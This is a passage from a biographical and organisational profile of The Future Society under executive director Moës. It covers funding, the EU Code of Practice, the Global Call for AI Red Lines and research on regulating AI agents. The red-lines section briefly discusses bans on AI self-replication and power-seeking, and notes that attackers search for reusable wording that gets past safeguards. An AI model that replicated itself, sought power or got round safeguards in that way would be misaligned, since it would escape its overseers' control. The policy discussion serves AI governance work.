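As executive director, Moës is in charge of management, strategy and what his Foresight Institute profile calls "stakeholder engagement". He is therefore responsible for everything The Future Society has published since early 2024, but his colleagues wrote and organised most of it, and few of the organisation's public statements carry his name.

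### Money and programmes

The Future Society is small. It had revenue of $996,245 in 2020 and $755,388 in 2021, according to American tax returns cited by InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups. In 2021 the organisation spent $725,188 and had net assets of $156,416, enough for about two and a half months at that rate. These figures predate Moës's appointment by more than two years, so they describe only the organisation before he took over.

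An organisation of that size depends on a few donors. In 2021 it disclosed grants totalling about $187,000 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the Minderoo Foundation, equivalent to a quarter of that year's revenue. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation gave it $250,000 in 2022. Keeping such donors is probably a large part of the "engagement" in his job description.

The Future Society's website lists three programmes, on international AI governance, European AI governance and AI security policy. In 2022 the staff were helping Ghana and Tunisia develop national AI policies, and they launched an online course with UNESCO on AI in the courts. Since 2024 they have written mostly about the dangers of advanced AI and, more recently, about Europe's supply of computing power. The turn to the risks of advanced AI had begun by October 2023, before Moës became director, according to material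 InfluenceWatch gathered that month.

### The Paris consultation and the Athens Roundtable

In his first year as director, The Future Society ran an open consultation ahead of the AI Action Summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The organization published an interim report in November 2024, based on contributions from 84 experts. The report identified four shifts needed in AI governance and made recommendations.

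The consultation later grew. According to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI website, thousands of citizens and experts took part in it and in a separate civil society poll, and they prioritized "clear and enforceable red lines for advanced AI". People who answer an open consultation on AI are probably more worried about AI than most people, so this kind of exercise is useful for collecting proposals but doesn't reliably measure how many people support them.

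The Future Society planned to present the full results on 9 December 2024 at the Athens Roundtable, a yearly conference on AI and the rule of law that it co-founded in 2019. The conference's location changes, with editions in Washington in 2023 and London in 2025. The 2022 edition had more than 1,000 participants from 112 countries. The sixth edition, in 2024, was about how countries can coordinate to hold AI developers and users accountable.

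At the end of 2024, Moës published a message, signed as executive director, on the organisation's work that year, its tenth anniversary and the outlook for AI governance in 2025. It is the clearest example since his appointment of a public statement by him rather than a colleague, though a year-end message to supporters is also partly promotional.

### The Code of Practice

The AI Act sets out the duties of general-purpose AI providers in broad terms, and the Code of Practice explains how a company can meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still meet these duties and needs another way to show that it complies.

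The independent experts who chaired the drafting presented a third version on 11 March 2025 and opened the last round of comments, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The Future Society replied with five recommendations, one for each area it wanted improved. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) credits the final text to 13 experts, with input from over 1,000 participants, including model providers, academics and civil society groups. Other participants may therefore also have asked for any late change that matched one of The Future Society's recommendations.

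The final Code came out on 10 July 2025, and The Future Society posted a response the same day. In the New York Times article *European Union Unveils Rules for Powerful A.I. Systems*, Satariano (2025) reported that Google and OpenAI were still reviewing the text and that Meta had signalled it would not sign. Some critics accused the regulators of watering down the rules to win industry support, according to an excerpt of the article on the news site OODA Loop.

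The industry had the opposite complaint. Boniface de Champris, a policy manager at the technology trade association CCIA Europe, said in the association's *AI Act* (2025) that the Code still imposed "a disproportionate burden on AI providers" after months of delays. The Commission presented the Code as a tool to help companies comply.

The critics were right that the drafters had a reason to ask for less, since a voluntary code achieves little if the largest companies refuse to sign. The complaint about the burden would be more persuasive if the Code applied to small firms in general, but Satariano described its targets as a small number of companies, such as OpenAI, Microsoft and Google.

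Moës had objected in 2023 to companies assessing their own safety, but neither The Future Society's *Press Room* nor OODA Loop's extract is evidence of what he said about the Code, or that he was among the critics. The *Press Room* lists the New York Times article, with a date two months too late, but it gives only headlines and names no member of staff. The critics in OODA Loop's extract are anonymous.

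### The call for red lines

The Future Society's most visible project under Moës is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. A red line is a use or behaviour of AI that every country agrees to ban. The call urges governments to agree on such bans, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. They had not done so by early December 2026.

Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the call at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. The launch announcement, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), lists The Future Society, the French Center for AI Safety and a research centre at Berkeley as the organisers. More than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed by the launch, and those totals later passed 300 and 90 respectively.

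Niki Iliadis, The Future Society's director of global AI governance, was one of the two lead organisers. Nicolas Miailhe, who had stayed on as non-executive chairman, signed the call. The campaign's main page doesn't list Moës as a signatory, and the announcement doesn't quote him. He presumably approved the project, but it is publicly associated with Iliadis and her partners.

The campaign does not endorse any particular red line, which made the call easier to sign. An economist worried about mass surveillance and a computer scientist worried about losing control of AI could both support it without agreeing on any specific ban.

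*AI governance through global red lines* gives examples of two kinds of ban. Some restrict how people use AI, such as a ban on governments letting an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons. Others restrict how the system itself behaves, such as a requirement that it refuse to help anyone with a biological weapon. The paper treats this second kind as a problem of engineering and proof, and describes two difficulties.

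One difficulty is defining what to ban. A ban on self-replication is fairly easy to define, because an AI system either copies itself without permission or doesn't, but a ban on "power-seeking" is harder. An agent that requests more computing power to finish a job has increased its power, but perhaps only as much as the job required. The essay proposes marking out clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable cases, then narrowing the grey area between them.

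The other difficulty is proof. Suppose that governments tolerate at most one failure per million requests for help with a biological weapon. A developer who tests the model on randomly chosen requests needs about three million tests without a single failure to be 95% confident of meeting the limit. If the true rate were exactly one in a million, the chance of three million clean results would be

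(1 − 0.000001)^3,000,000 ≈ 5%.

Even that result applies only to requests like those in the test. Attackers look for wording that gets past the safeguards rather than choosing at random, and once they find it they can use it again.

The essay concludes that developers of current language models probably cannot prove that their systems will stay within a red line. It argues that they should then have to redesign those systems, just as the operator of a nuclear plant must prove that it is safe before switching it on. This position is consistent, but it is hard to reconcile with the campaign's claim that red lines are the lowest common denominator among rival states. Most governments would agree that AI should not help anyone build a biological weapon, but far fewer would agree to keep today's chatbots off the market until somebody invents a kind of AI that can meet the standard of proof.

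Bans on uses of AI are a more promising start, because they don't require anyone to prove how a model will behave, and they have precedents. The campaign points out that the United States and China have agreed to keep nuclear launch decisions away from AI, and that all 193 UNESCO members adopted a text against social scoring and mass surveillance. But the UNESCO text is only a recommendation, and the campaign wants enforcement.

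In December 2025, at The Future Society's seventh Athens Roundtable in London, 76 experts met in a closed-door session to discuss how to put red lines into practice. They identified the main groups of risks and called for technical thresholds that authorities can enforce, ways to verify compliance, and standards based on existing international law. Another session covered AI incidents, the subject of one of Moës's OECD groups. Participants favoured standard reports and secure data sharing.

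### AI agents under the AI Act

The staff's most detailed research since 2024 is about AI agents, which the AI Act's drafters did not have in mind. In an April 2025 talk, *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, Staes-Polet (2025) presented a report that The Future Society was about to publish. The team had reviewed the literature, interviewed experts and matched possible safeguards to articles of the Act.

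Staes-Polet described an agent as a general-purpose model with extra software around it, such as access to outside tools. The Act's rules for models and its rules for high-risk systems can therefore apply at once. To identify risks, the company that makes the model maps the broad ways it could cause harm, the company that builds an agent on it works out specific scenarios, and the business that uses the agent may only have to fill in a form. Staes-Polet put particular responsibility on the model's maker, which has the most expertise and money.

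A year later, in *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), two of the organisation's senior associates and a law professor in Jerusalem asked how well these rules work. The paper opens with an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine for a month. Claude found suppliers and adjusted its stock, but it sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to employees who asked and lost money. An improved version did better at Anthropic, then lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's offices and gave away a games console.

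Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems, and an agent that runs a shop probably isn't one. For high-risk agents, the Act relies on accuracy, consistency and robustness, which Gardhouse and colleagues consider a poor fit for systems that act over long periods. For example, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would look excellent on a test of single steps, but it would complete a task that needs 100 correct steps in a row only about 37% of the time.

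Gardhouse and colleagues also found that the Act contains little about people who deliberately misuse agents, while the Code of Practice requires model providers to take extensive precautions. On this point the Code, which critics called watered down, is stricter than the Act. But Gardhouse and colleagues warned that leaving so much to codes and standards gives companies wide discretion.

Enforcement is also divided between national authorities, which supervise AI systems, and the EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. If an AI travel agent built on someone else's model leaks a customer's passport details, the fault may lie in the model or in the software around it, and the authorities may lose time working out which of them should handle the case. The duties for high-risk systems won't help soon, because the EU has postponed them to December 2027 or August 2028, depending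 on the system.

The vending machine experiments date from 2025, and agents have improved since, so the results are a poor guide to how a current model would run a shop. The legal argument depends less on these results, because companies give better agents longer tasks and less supervision, which makes occasional checks by a regulator less useful.

In 2026 The Future Society also published work on Europe's computing capacity and its dependence on foreign AI. Its press list for that May includes an article in The Innovator, "Beware of Geeks Bearing Gifts: Europe's AI Conundrum". The list doesn't name Moës, but he is a likely source because The Innovator had interviewed him in 2023.
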